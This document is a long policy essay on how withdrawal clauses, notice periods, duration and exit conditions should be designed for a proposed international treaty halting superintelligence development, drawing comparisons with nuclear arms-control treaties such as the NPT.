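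How capable a departing state's AI would be depends heavily on the date of the halt. Under Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause development in 2035 once AI had reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. A state that left during that pause would take expert-level AI researchers with it. The MIRI draft aims to stop before such systems exist, partly for this reason. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), a talk on an early version of the draft, Scher warns that inspectors can keep track of a few thousand human researchers but would find it much harder to check whether somebody's models were doing AI research.

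### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the number needed falls threefold each year. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that it falls about sixfold each year. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed about sevenfold, according to the 2024 estimate.

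The treaty in the MIRI draft is meant to last decades. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would fit under its limit of 10^24 after about four years if algorithms improved threefold a year, or about two and a half years if they improved sixfold. The draft restricts research on algorithms to prevent this, and if the restriction worked, the number of operations needed would fall much more slowly. But the restriction would no longer apply to France after withdrawal, and French researchers could then use whatever they had thought of in the meantime.

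In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train. Some of those models had advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that much of the recent improvement had come from better algorithms and that progress could speed up as AI does more of the research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said computing power is still important. He also thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so other developers may not yet be able to train such models with so little computation.

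In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying computing power. Plan A would make algorithmic discoveries public on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them, which becomes less plausible as the necessary cluster shrinks. Vladimir Nesov replied in the same thread that "most" models may not include the strongest ones. Nesov used a figure of 3 × 10^26 for Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's top models, and guessed that a larger model planned for 2027 would take about 1.5 × 10^27.

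The table applies these numbers to France's 100,000 chips. The last column assumes that sixfold progress continues for a year.

| Training run | Operations | Time needed now | Time needed a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10^24 | 21 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Upper bound for most of Anthropic's 2026 models | 10^26 | 29 days | 5 days |
| Claude Fable 5.0, on Nesov's assumption | 3 × 10^26 | 87 days | 2 weeks |
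| A larger model in 2027, by Nesov's guess | 1.5 × 10^27 | 14 months | 10 weeks |

Nesov is right that the disclosure does not establish how much computation the dangerous capabilities need. Even so, the range in the table is a concern for a withdrawal clause, because France could repeat the final training run of a leading 2026 model within weeks or months of leaving and would have the rest of the year's computing to go further.

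Instead of limiting operations, a treaty could limit pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on this measure. Such a limit would not go out of date as algorithms improved. But pretraining loss does not reflect later training, in which developers teach a model to write code or solve scientific problems, and a limit on it would bind a departing state no longer than any other limit would.

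### The comparison with nuclear breakout

In nuclear arms control, breakout time usually means how long a state needs to produce enough weapon-grade material for one bomb. For uranium, the IAEA's benchmark is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form. Breakout time depends on how much uranium the state already has, how enriched it is, and how many centrifuges the state can run. The 2015 deal with Iran lengthened the country's breakout time from two or three months to about a year, by the American government's estimate, because Iran removed centrifuges and shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad. These estimates don't include the time Iran would have needed to build the weapon itself.

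The IAEA plans its inspections around how quickly a state could turn nuclear material into a bomb. It aims to detect a diversion of plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, and of low-enriched uranium, which takes much longer to turn into a bomb, within about a year. An AI authority could similarly inspect most often the clusters that a state could most quickly put to forbidden use.

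The authority would have a harder time choosing the intervals. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb stays the same, while the number of operations needed to train a given model falls by a factor of three or six each year. A state that wants more enriched uranium has to build plants and feed them, which takes time and leaves traces. A data centre can often switch from serving customers to training by running different software. Scher suggests that the authority could slow this switch by requiring slow connections between groups of chips, which would hardly affect ordinary use but would make a large training run very inefficient. A departing state would first have to rewire its data centres. Scher calls this early-stage research and notes that the limits might fail if developers got better at training across scattered chips.

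Nuclear inspectors also know what a bomb requires. The IAEA can report how much uranium Iran has enriched, but nobody can tell a government how many months France is from superintelligence.

### How long rivals would have

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a pause between two countries, works out how quickly one of them would have to respond if the other broke it. The follower starts six months behind the leader and gets 81 percent of its initial progress by picking up the leader's advances. If the leader stops and the follower carries on, the follower needs 12 months to draw level, because there is less and less to copy as the gap closes. The leader can restart in time only if

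D + ℓ < T,

where D is the time it takes to detect the follower's programme, ℓ is the time it takes to restart, and T is the time the follower needs to catch up.

In the model, T shrinks even while both countries comply. The pause freezes their models but lets them keep adding chips, so a programme launched later goes faster. T falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. A government that took ten months to notice and respond would be in time at the start but too late a year later. T is shorter still when the countries are closely matched: a follower six months behind, with as much computing power as the leader, would catch up in 4.4 months even at the start of the pause. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, so China is closer to that case than France would be.

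Gan chose the inputs for illustration, and some of them are pessimistic. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, but Epoch AI's growth figure implies a doubling time of nearly nine months, which would make T shrink more slowly. A state that caught up with a frozen frontier would also still be far from winning the race. In Gan's main example, the leader could wait out a three-year pause and still be first to build AI that surpasses top human experts, because the follower's research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's pace. If that is roughly right, a middling power that withdrew alone would reach the frontier quickly and then slow down, but the United States or China would not slow down in the same way.

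### Cheating without leaving

A state determined to race might stay in the treaty and break it secretly, since announcing its withdrawal would draw attention. The Soviet Union's conduct under the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is good evidence for this objection. It was one of the three governments that held the convention's official texts, and it could have left on three months' notice. Instead it stayed and expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at supposedly civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and the government blamed the deaths on bad meat. Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992.

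Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and accepted inspections. During the 1980s it worked secretly on enriching uranium, partly at the same research centre that inspectors visited to check its declared material. After it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, it started a crash effort to turn its safeguarded reactor fuel into a bomb. Inspectors came that November and found all the fuel in place. The outside world learned how large the programme was only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Iraq too stayed in the treaty throughout, although it could have left on three months' notice.

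The objection holds only if a state can hide a project big enough to matter. The Soviet Union could because the convention provided for no inspections, and Iraq could because the IAEA checked only what Iraq had declared. An AI authority would look for undeclared sites from the start, and large ones are conspicuous. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them would use 70 megawatts before cooling. Scher is confident that inspectors could find big data centres. He is much less sure about small ones or a secret research group, and he worries that the United States and China might each set aside some chips and top scientists in case the other was doing the same. Better algorithms make this worse by shrinking the project a state would have to hide.

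Cheating is therefore the greater danger if inspections are weak or the necessary cluster is small, but a racing state does better to leave if inspections are strong and the cluster has to be large. So the wording of a withdrawal clause matters most in the treaties with the best verification. A state can also do both, as North Korea did, by cheating first and giving notice when inspectors are close to catching it. It then starts its breakout with the progress it has already made in secret.

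Gan's model gives a rough idea of how a government might choose. In the main example, two countries each get 2.5 if both keep a pause. A country that advances gets 3.2 if the other does not respond in time and 1.0 if the other responds and both race, so advancing is the better choice only if the chance of no timely response is above about 68 percent. A state that cheats must be that confident that inspectors will miss the violation, while a state that leaves openly must be that confident that other governments will do nothing even though they know. The payoffs are invented, but the comparison still applies, and a government that had studied North Korea's case might reasonably think that other governments are more likely to hesitate than inspectors are to miss a violation.

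### Leaders who fear superintelligence

Scher points to a difference between AI and nuclear weapons that should make racing less attractive. A bomb gives its owner an advantage over other countries, but a superintelligence that its makers cannot control would kill them too. Leaders who believed this would have no reason to race, but they would have to believe it quite strongly. In Gan's example, the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if one country advances alone, and advancing is still tempting. With the other numbers unchanged, that chance would have to exceed about 34 percent for a country to do better by keeping the pause, even if it was sure that nobody would respond. Fear of a disaster also has not always stopped governments from building the means to cause it. Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or more, which Finke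 cites as a sign of how seriously leaders took the risk, yet both superpowers went on adding warheads afterwards.

Governments would also have to keep believing that superintelligence is dangerous. A treaty of unlimited duration has to survive changes of government, and American membership of UNESCO has not. The halt might also weaken that belief, because its purpose is to give researchers time to make AI safe. As they made progress, some government would probably decide that they had done enough. Others might disagree, and there would be no agreed test to settle it.

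Fear of a race can also weaken the treaty, because a terrified government will hesitate to race even if another government starts. Gan finds this effect using the AI Futures Project's much grimmer estimates, in which a race brings an 80 percent chance of catastrophe and a three-year pause about 2 percent. The leader would then rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout, so its threat to resume development is not credible, and no amount of monitoring can deter a follower that knows this. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research has made a race more survivable. So even if most governments feared a race, one that was less afraid could leave and expect the others to hold back, unless they could stop it without racing.

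### Warning the rivals

A state that withdraws lawfully at least gives notice. In Gan's formula, an announced departure reduces the detection time D to zero, so the other countries need only act before T runs out. This is a strong argument for a withdrawal clause, because a state with no lawful way out would have more reason to cheat, and D could then be years.

The warning is useful only to governments that can respond and agree on how. The United States and China could respond, since their chips would be in declared data centres and they could restart development within weeks. Most other countries could do nothing by themselves except complain. Putting pressure on the departing state would require several governments to cooperate, and the MIRI draft includes sabotage and bombing as a last resort. Resuming development needs nobody's agreement, so a frightened government would find it the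 easiest response, but it would end the halt.

Scher and colleagues warn that if one country withdraws to race, "others might follow". The notice rules would make this more likely. France's lawful withdrawal would not be a breach, so the other parties could not use it to suspend the treaty under Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention*. They would have to give notice themselves and wait out their own 12 months. If China took three months to decide, it would still be under inspection for three months after France was free, and by the arithmetic above France could finish three runs of 10^26 operations in that time. It would therefore be prudent for China to give notice within days of France and take it back later if France changed its mind, which the default rules allow. The United States would see China's notice and do the same. Within a month, several countries could have given notice even though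 none of them, except perhaps France, had decided to race.

If France withdrew, its neighbours would not necessarily follow. No other party left the NPT after North Korea did, although South Korea and Japan had good reason to be afraid and the technical ability to build nuclear weapons. Both had an American promise to defend them, and American nuclear weapons had deterred attacks on them for decades. That promise still worked because a country that has the bomb can be deterred from using it. A superintelligence might leave nobody able to retaliate, so a similar promise to France's neighbours would have to include stopping France before it built one.

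## Choosing the grounds, the notice period and the duration

France could leave the treaty to race because it could judge its own reasons for leaving and was free to go after a fixed notice period. The drafters of an AI treaty would choose those terms, and could also give no right to leave. Few people have studied these choices. Finke notes that proposals for limiting AI have focused on the restrictions and paid little attention to how they end.

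### Whether to allow withdrawal

The negotiators of the United Nations Charter left out a withdrawal clause in 1945, though they put on record that the UN would not compel a member to stay if exceptional circumstances drove it to leave. The UN's predecessor, the League of Nations, had let members leave on two years' notice, and Japan, Germany and Italy did. Indonesia announced its departure from the UN in January 1965, in protest at Malaysia's seat on the Security Council, and came back in September 1966. The UN treated the absence as a pause in cooperation and did not ask Indonesia to apply again. A treaty without a withdrawal clause can therefore still lose a member, but the legal status of the departure then has to be settled afterwards.

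If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention presumes that states may not leave it. Some lawyers regard this presumption as customary law, which would bind even states that have not ratified the Convention, such as the United States. Barbara Koremenos cites them in *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of her study of treaty design. The average agreement in the study's random sample does contain a withdrawal provision.

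The most developed case against a right to leave comes from writing on federations. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that a union's members can settle into staying together or breaking up, that staying together is better for all of them, and that a constitution without a right to secede commits them to staying. *I am leaving EU* (Huysmans and Crombez, 2016) objects to later such models because they assume that staying is always best, that no member can leave without a clause, and that leaving under a clause costs nothing.

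The assumption that staying is best probably holds for a halt on superintelligence, at least until researchers know how to make one safe, so it fits an AI treaty better than a federation. But a state can always turn inspectors away without withdrawing, as North Korea did while still a party to the NPT. Norway left its union with Sweden peacefully in 1905 without a withdrawal clause. The Soviet constitution promised every republic the right to secede, yet violence accompanied the breakup. Huysmans and Crombez see no obvious relationship between clauses, departures and violence in such cases. In their own model, a clause that makes leaving suitably burdensome does not make departures more likely, because a member that wants to leave badly enough can do so anyway.

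A ban on leaving an AI treaty would mostly change what the other parties could do. Any departure would be a breach from the first day, so they could suspend their own duties without giving notice. But they would lose the warning that a lawful departure gives them, and that warning seems more valuable than being able to suspend without notice, if governments would act on it.

Because the United States and China can amend the MIRI draft between themselves, they could lengthen the notice period or abolish the right to withdraw while a party such as France was still deciding whether to leave. The right cannot restrain the two governments that control the inspectors if those governments can cancel it, so changes to the withdrawal article should require the consent of every party they would bind.

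### The grounds

Some treaties let a state withdraw without giving a reason. A member of the International Monetary Fund may leave at any time, and a party to the Open Skies Treaty need only give six months' notice. Governments therefore don't have to invent an emergency, and the other parties don't have to argue about it. In practice, these clauses are only a little looser than a supreme-interests clause, because nobody has ever stopped a withdrawal by ruling that a state's supreme interests were safe.

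The supreme-interests clause usually requires a withdrawing state to give its reasons. That did little to deter North Korea from withdrawing, but other governments can check stated reasons, and some reasons for leaving an AI treaty would be fairly easy to check. If France said that a country outside the treaty was building an enormous data centre, satellite images could show whether it was.

Scher and colleagues adopt the standard wording in the MIRI draft but leave out the duty to state the extraordinary events behind a withdrawal. To withdraw, France would have to decide that its supreme interests were in jeopardy, but it would not have to explain why. The drafters could require a statement of reasons by adding one sentence.

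Finke uses four criteria to grade withdrawal for extraordinary events against other ways that limits on AI could end. Accuracy is how well the arrangement tracks whether the risks of AI have fallen. Verifiability is how easily everyone can tell that the condition for ending the limits has been met. The other two are how much sovereignty states keep and whether earlier treaties offer a successful precedent. Finke would give accuracy the most weight, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

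| How the limits end | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The treaty makes no provision | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| On a fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A state withdraws over extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| On conditions that a new body will specify | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

These ratings are one researcher's judgments, and Finke rates the precedent for making no provision as low in the text but medium in the table. The low rating for the accuracy of withdrawal is also a little unfair, since a government leaves because the treaty no longer suits it, and nobody designed the clause to measure whether AI had become safe. The low rating for verifiability is more serious, because parties have disagreed before about whether a departure was legitimate, and Finke expects such disputes to create tension.

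A treaty could avoid those disputes by appointing a body to rule on a state's reasons for leaving. The Executive Council is the obvious candidate in the MIRI draft, but it would be a poor judge. If France wanted to leave because a Chinese inspector had treated it unfairly, China would help decide whether that reason was good enough, and China could veto a ruling against its own withdrawal. A panel of independent jurists would be fairer, though a state that lost before the panel would probably leave anyway. The ruling would still make an unjustified departure a breach and give the other parties legal grounds to respond. But governments that value an easy way out might refuse to sign a treaty that let outsiders rule their withdrawal unjustified.

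States would agree more readily to a review confined to facts. An AI treaty could list the events that permit withdrawal, as the British and Americans proposed for the test ban, but include only two that inspectors or satellites can confirm: another party has trained a model above the limit, or a country outside the treaty has built a cluster large enough to train one. That list would not cover France's grievance about its school model. Drafters could cover it by allowing a state to leave if an outside panel found that the authority had wrongly refused a training run and the authority then refused it again.

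The treaty could also regulate how a government decides to withdraw, without restricting its reasons. Huysmans and Crombez describe Ethiopia's constitution, under which a region may secede only after two-thirds of its parliament and then a majority of its voters agree. A treaty could likewise require a vote of the national legislature before a withdrawal notice is valid. Anyone can check whether a vote took place, and the requirement would stop a single leader from withdrawing on impulse. In a one-party state, however, the vote would be a formality, so the rule would slow the United States more than China.

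### Who receives the notice

The withdrawal article in the MIRI draft requires a departing state to notify only the Coalition Technical Body, the part of the authority that carries out inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, requires a state to notify every other party, the convention's executive council and the UN Security Council, and to state the extraordinary events behind its withdrawal. The Biological Weapons Convention also requires notice to the Security Council.

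Inspectors need early notice of a withdrawal because they have a year's work to do before the state is free of its obligations. But they cannot impose sanctions or offer concessions, and if the notice went only to them, the governments that can would depend on someone passing it on. The United States and China would hear of it at once, but other governments might not. If France were withdrawing, a neighbour that wanted to protect itself would need the whole year as much as the United States and China would.

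The draft gives the parties few ways to respond to a notice of withdrawal. Under its dispute procedure, any party can raise a concern about another, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Scher and colleagues halved the ten days that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for an explanation because AI can move so fast. If the explanation doesn't resolve the concern, the Executive Council can investigate, and if it finds a violation it can order extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force. This procedure would still cover France during its notice period, but the council could not take these measures in response to the notice alone, because giving notice is not a violation.

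It would help if the treaty required all the parties to meet soon after a notice arrives, as Open Skies does within 60 days. A government with a real grievance could then raise it with parties that wanted that government to stay, and a government without one would have to explain itself in person. It would also help to let inspectors come more often during the notice period, without anyone having to allege a violation. More frequent visits would be a nuisance for a France that was leaving over its school model, but a much bigger problem for a France that was quietly preparing a training run.

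Sometimes a state needs relief from one rule but does not want to leave the treaty. Many treaties have an escape clause for this, which excuses a party from a duty for a while. Koremenos found that the average agreement in her sample has none, and in *The Continent of International Law* (2016), which reports the study, she emphasizes details such as whether a state needs approval to use one. An escape clause that covered a single training run, with a panel to approve it, would give France what it wanted for its schools and keep its data centres under inspection. It might also help the other parties judge France's motives, since a state that turned down the exception and left anyway probably wanted more than a school model.

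### The notice period

Arms control treaties mostly require three or six months' notice.

| Notice | Treaties and proposals |
|---|---|
| 3 months | NPT, Biological Weapons Convention, Chemical Weapons Convention (90 days), New START |
| 4 months | Finke's recommendation for an AI agreement |
| 6 months | ABM Treaty, INF Treaty, START I, Open Skies, landmine convention |
| 12 months | Outer Space Treaty, Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, Paris climate agreement, MIRI draft |
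| 2 years | Washington Naval Treaty |

The notice period mainly protects the parties that stay. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) sets out the reasoning for environmental treaties, where each state is tempted to let the others bear the cost. If a state could leave overnight, the others would constantly worry about a sudden departure, and some would not join. A long notice period makes opportunistic withdrawal less likely. But it also burdens a state that has to leave because circumstances have changed, so drafters have to decide which danger worries them more.

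The Vienna Convention's default notice period is 12 months, but Huysmans and Crombez report that more than half of the sample in Koremenos's data uses some other period. Koremenos and Nau collected notice periods for 86 agreements, probably the ones with an exit clause in their sample of 142. Finke's four months falls at the 28th percentile of those 86, so most of them require a longer wait. The percentile is a weak guide for an AI treaty because the sample is largely bilateral and includes trade, environmental and human rights agreements. Compared with arms control treaties, four months is quite ordinary and the MIRI draft's 12 months is long.

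Finke arrives at four months by considering a situation in which China and the members of NATO have signed an agreement that caps the computing power used to train an AI. A few countries have not signed, and their ability to build advanced AI is much smaller but not negligible. The signatories cannot switch off each other's chips, and they cannot reliably prevent or predict growth in computing power outside the agreement.

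One of the outsiders, previously far behind, then obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap. That puts it roughly level with the leading signatories, and it starts building a data centre for the chips. The signatories need to be free of the cap in time to stay ahead. Finke assumes that the cap is about what a single American data centre contributes to one of today's leading training runs. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, but the fastest completed construction of a leading AI data centre took about four. If a signatory gives notice when the outsider starts building, a four-month notice period frees it from the cap as the outsider's chips start running.

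The argument is coherent, but it depends on somebody noticing the construction on the first day. If detection took two months, the outsider would have a two-month head start, which may not matter much to signatories that were well ahead. The size of the cap matters more. Finke points out that construction could go faster if the smallest data centre that the agreement restricts were easier to build, as it would be under the MIRI draft's limits. At 40 percent of peak speed, about 240 H100s can perform 10^24 operations in four months. That is 30 servers of eight chips each, and installing them in an existing building might take a few weeks. With a cap that low, Finke's reasoning would lead to a notice period of weeks.

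Scher and colleagues chose 12 months to give inspectors time to remove or disable the departing state's large clusters and confirm that it can no longer train a dangerous model. The period isn't meant to help a state keep up with an outsider, and a government that left the MIRI agreement for that purpose would have to hand over the chips it needed.

The two proposals protect against different dangers, and each works badly against the danger the other addresses. If an outsider builds its data centre in four months and a signatory has to wait 12, the outsider can train for eight months while the signatory is still under the cap. Suppose instead that there is no outsider, but France wants to race and may keep its 100,000 chips. The other governments would have about five months between France's letter and its first run of 10^26 operations if the notice period is four months, and about 13 if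 it is 12. Five months looks short, given that the Security Council spent two of its three months in 1993 agreeing on a request to North Korea.

One treaty could use both periods. A state might leave on four months' notice if the technical body had confirmed that an outsider was building a cluster large enough to break the limit, and on twelve months' notice otherwise. But a government already inclined to race could use the outsider as an excuse to leave. It may be better to keep the treaty intact and have the director-general raise the limit for everybody. This would be faster than any notice period, though the change would last only if Washington and Beijing agreed to it within thirty days.

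Drafters can also bar states from giving notice in the early years. Huikuri and Shim (2025), in *Balancing International Commitments and Democratic Accountability*, ask why agreements differ in how long a state must stay committed after deciding to leave. This period can be much longer than the notice period. The Paris climate agreement barred withdrawal notices for its first three years and then required a year's wait. President Trump announced the American withdrawal in June 2017, but it took effect only on 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost. His successor rejoined, and the United States was outside the agreement for 107 days.

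A rule barring withdrawal for the first four years would protect a halt against one government's change of mind in most democracies, because they would hold an election in that time. It would not have this effect in China, which has no competitive national elections. It would also trap a signatory that discovered a threat from outside the treaty in the first year, and that government might start to cheat. The MIRI draft has no such rule, so a state could give notice the day after the treaty entered into force.

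### Unlimited or fixed duration

The MIRI draft would last indefinitely, with a conference every three years to review it. Scher and colleagues suggest that even three years may be too long in such a fast-changing field. They want the limits to remain until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, and they list some possible signs of that: years of success in keeping AI systems to their intended goals, wide agreement that the methods would work on a superintelligence, strong controls against misuse, and a single, careful international project. The draft does not make any of these an automatic trigger for lifting the limits.

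Finke recommends a five-year treaty. During that time, a new organization would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to deal with AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the parties would then have to accept them. If the parties could not agree by the end of the fifth year, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A state could withdraw in the meantime on four months' notice.

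The model for this is the ozone treaty of 1985. Its parties were not yet sure what to restrict, so they committed to research and settled the binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke reverses the order for AI, because AI develops far more quickly than the ozone layer thins. The limits would apply from the start, and the parties would decide later how to lift them.

Koremenos finds that the typical agreement in her sample has a fixed term, as do more than 80 percent of the economic agreements in it. A fixed term spares governments from making a permanent promise based on beliefs that may change. But when a treaty expires, it releases every party on the same day. Nobody has to give notice, state a reason or look like the one who broke the halt, and every government knows the date years ahead. Finke adds that companies and others who wanted to influence the decision on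 renewal could plan around that date.

The pause would also make the race that followed it faster. If the world's computing power kept growing 2.6-fold a year, which is unlikely but not impossible, there would be about 119 times as much after five years and about 800 times as much after seven. The MIRI draft's optional cap on chip production would greatly reduce this growth. Finke would make the end of the pause less abrupt by raising the limit in several steps, which seems wise whatever the term. Scher and colleagues object to short terms because nobody knows how hard it is to make a superintelligence safe. They accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the danger substantially, but they doubt that anyone can be confident it would be enough.

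The effect of a fixed term depends on what happens if the parties disagree about extending it. Under Finke's proposal an extension needs their agreement, so a party can end the treaty by refusing. Finke suggests that the consent of a chosen group of states might be enough to move to the next phase. The NPT let a majority of the parties extend it for all of them after 25 years, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. A government that disagreed could still withdraw, but it would have had to do so alone and give its reasons. An AI treaty with a five-year term and a majority vote would give states a date to reconsider without letting one of them end the halt by abstaining. The United States and China would probably refuse to let a majority bind them, and without both of them the extension would achieve little.

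If every state able to build advanced AI had joined, Finke would not include a withdrawal clause. The case for the clause rests on the possibility that an outsider could catch up, and its use in the ABM Treaty and the NPT was controversial. This position is less harsh than it sounds because Finke's agreement has a fixed term. Without a clause, a signatory would have to wait at most five years to leave, or seven if it had agreed to the extension. Leaving the clause out of the MIRI draft would bind a state for decades.

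Finke's evidence for leaving the clause out is weaker than the argument. It consists of the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the trouble over the other two treaties, but the naval treaty did allow its parties to withdraw. Its record supports a long minimum term followed by a right to withdraw, though even that gave Japan two years to work on the *Yamato*.

Rising powers have their own reason to prefer a short term. Timothy Meyer argues in *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* that a state that expects to grow stronger loses more by accepting a treaty that is hard to leave. It will therefore often demand a larger share of the benefits, or an easier way out through a withdrawal clause or an expiry date. If China's leaders expected to have more chips than the Americans by the early 2030s, a five-year term would let them renegotiate from a stronger position,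 as Japan tried to do in 1934. The United States would have the opposite interest, and might concede a withdrawal clause to get a treaty with no end date.

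## What a state that leaves must give up

When North Korea left the NPT, it kept its reactor, its plutonium plant and the plutonium it had already separated. Article X puts no conditions on what a departing state may keep, and the IAEA's standard inspection agreement lasts only as long as the state belongs to the treaty. A government can therefore import nuclear technology as a member, give three months' notice and then use all of it for weapons. An AI treaty that let its members run large data centres would have the same gap, and the chips would need no conversion. Exit conditions could close this gap by specifying what a departing state may keep.

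### The nuclear proposals

Governments and experts made most of the proposals in the two years after North Korea's departure, ahead of the 2005 NPT review conference. At a preparatory meeting in 2004, France suggested that the Security Council could forbid a departing state to use the nuclear materials, facilities and technology it had acquired from others as a member, and that the state should return them to the suppliers. Germany wanted everything a state had obtained because of its membership, including know-how, to remain permanently in peaceful use under safeguards. A group of experts convened by Stanford and Princeton proposed keeping safeguards on all the nuclear material, plants and related equipment that a country possessed on the day it left.

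Bunn and Rhinelander, who collected these proposals, point out that it is unclear what the French one would have required North Korea to return. Soviet help began in the 1950s, long before North Korea joined the NPT. The reactor that produced its plutonium was a copy of a British one whose design was public, and the uranium probably came from North Korean mines. The Stanford and Princeton rule would have covered the whole complex, because it applied regardless of where the materials and equipment came from.

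A duty to return imports would work much better for AI. France buys its advanced chips from abroad, mostly from Nvidia, and could not copy them from a published design. China makes some of its own, so the rule would take less from China. To treat the two states alike, a drafter would have to cover everything on the departing state's territory.

Someone also has to enforce the conditions. Bunn and Rhinelander wanted the Security Council to announce that it would examine every withdrawal, decide whether the state was leaving to make nuclear weapons, and determine how to prevent it. A panel appointed by the UN secretary-general recommended that a withdrawal notice should trigger an immediate check of the state's compliance, on the Council's orders if necessary. Under both proposals, the Council would have to agree after the notice arrived, which it failed to do in 1993 and 2003.

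Pierre Goldschmidt, the former head of IAEA safeguards, proposed that the Security Council adopt a standing resolution before the next case arose. A state's withdrawal from the NPT would automatically count as a threat to international peace if the IAEA had found the state in breach of its safeguards agreement before it gave notice. Its nuclear material and equipment would stay under an older type of safeguards agreement that does not lapse after withdrawal. China could not have vetoed a rule already in force, although any new sanctions would still have needed its consent.

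The Security Council did much less in Resolution 1887, which it adopted unanimously in September 2009. It promised to address any notice of withdrawal without delay and affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving. It also encouraged exporters to require customers to agree that the supplier could demand its material and equipment back if the customer ended its safeguards agreement. The resolution contained no automatic measures.

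Holding a state liable for violations it committed before leaving is the least controversial of these ideas, and it would do the least to stop a race. The IAEA had twice found North Korea in breach before the country tested a bomb, and North Korea paid no damages. A government that expected to control a superintelligence would not worry much about a claim for compensation.

### Why Article X has not changed

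Bunn and Rhinelander hoped that the 2005 review conference would endorse their ideas, but it ended without a substantive agreement. The American delegation did not help when, according to Bunn and Timerbaev, it claimed that parties had a "sovereign right" to withdraw, apparently for any reason. The United States had taken a different position when it negotiated the treaty.

Supporters of reform tried again before the 2026 conference. In the Vienna Group of Ten's *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024), eleven governments, including those of Australia, Canada and Sweden, proposed principles on withdrawal. A departing state would remain liable for its violations, and other governments would make every diplomatic effort to change its mind, including by addressing its legitimate security needs. Nuclear material, equipment and technology it had acquired under the treaty's provision on peaceful uses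 would stay under IAEA safeguards or, if the IAEA's right to inspect had lapsed, under "fallback safeguards" carried out by other inspectors. The group also encouraged suppliers to include contract clauses requiring the buyer to dismantle or return equipment if it withdrew.

The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of about 120 mostly developing countries, has long opposed such proposals. Its members argue that Article X gives every party a sovereign right to leave, and that a conference cannot add conditions to that right without amending the treaty. This objection is weak on liability, because a state that leaves a treaty already remains responsible under general international law for its earlier violations. It is stronger on safeguards, because the standard safeguards agreement ends when a state leaves the NPT, and the Vienna Group wanted inspections to continue after that.

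The Vienna Group's wording also gives the objectors some reason for suspicion. Article X lets a party leave if "it decides" that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. The group's version allows withdrawal only when such events occur and does not specify who decides. If the parties had adopted it, other governments could have argued that a withdrawal was valid only if the events had really occurred. That would have been a claim to a power of review that the 1968 text does not clearly give them.

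These principles seem to have made no progress. The NPT Preparatory Committee's *Chair's summary* (2024) of the meeting that received the paper has 152 paragraphs, and none deals with withdrawal under Article X. The review conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an outcome document, the third in a row to do so. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, describe how successive drafts shrank from 13 pages to eight. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the last draft dealt with disarmament, non-proliferation, the Middle East, peaceful uses and the review process. Neither account mentions withdrawal among the subjects that delegates fought over or cut.

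A dispute over Iran ended the conference. The United States insisted on a line stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the conference president had dropped an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its nuclear sites. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) recounts that the president could have tabled the text and made one side block it in public, but chose not to. The next review conference is in 2031.

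Parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty decide by consensus, so any new exit condition would have needed Iran's agreement, and many members of Iran's parliament already favoured leaving. A state that is considering withdrawal has a strong reason to block rules about what it must give up. Drafters of an AI treaty would do better to put these conditions in the original text, because few governments expect to be the first to leave while they are still negotiating it.

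### Article XV of the MIRI draft

Under Article XV of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a state could withdraw if it decided that its supreme interests were in jeopardy and gave the technical body 12 months' notice. During those months, it would have to help the inspectors and the Executive Council's members certify that it would be unable to develop, train or deploy dangerous AI systems after leaving. In particular, it would have to send every cluster above the limit of 16 H100s, along with its advanced chipmaking equipment, to a controlled location abroad approved by the Executive Council, or make the hardware permanently unusable. After it left, other states could still take "Protective Actions" against it, up to and including military force, if they had credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence.

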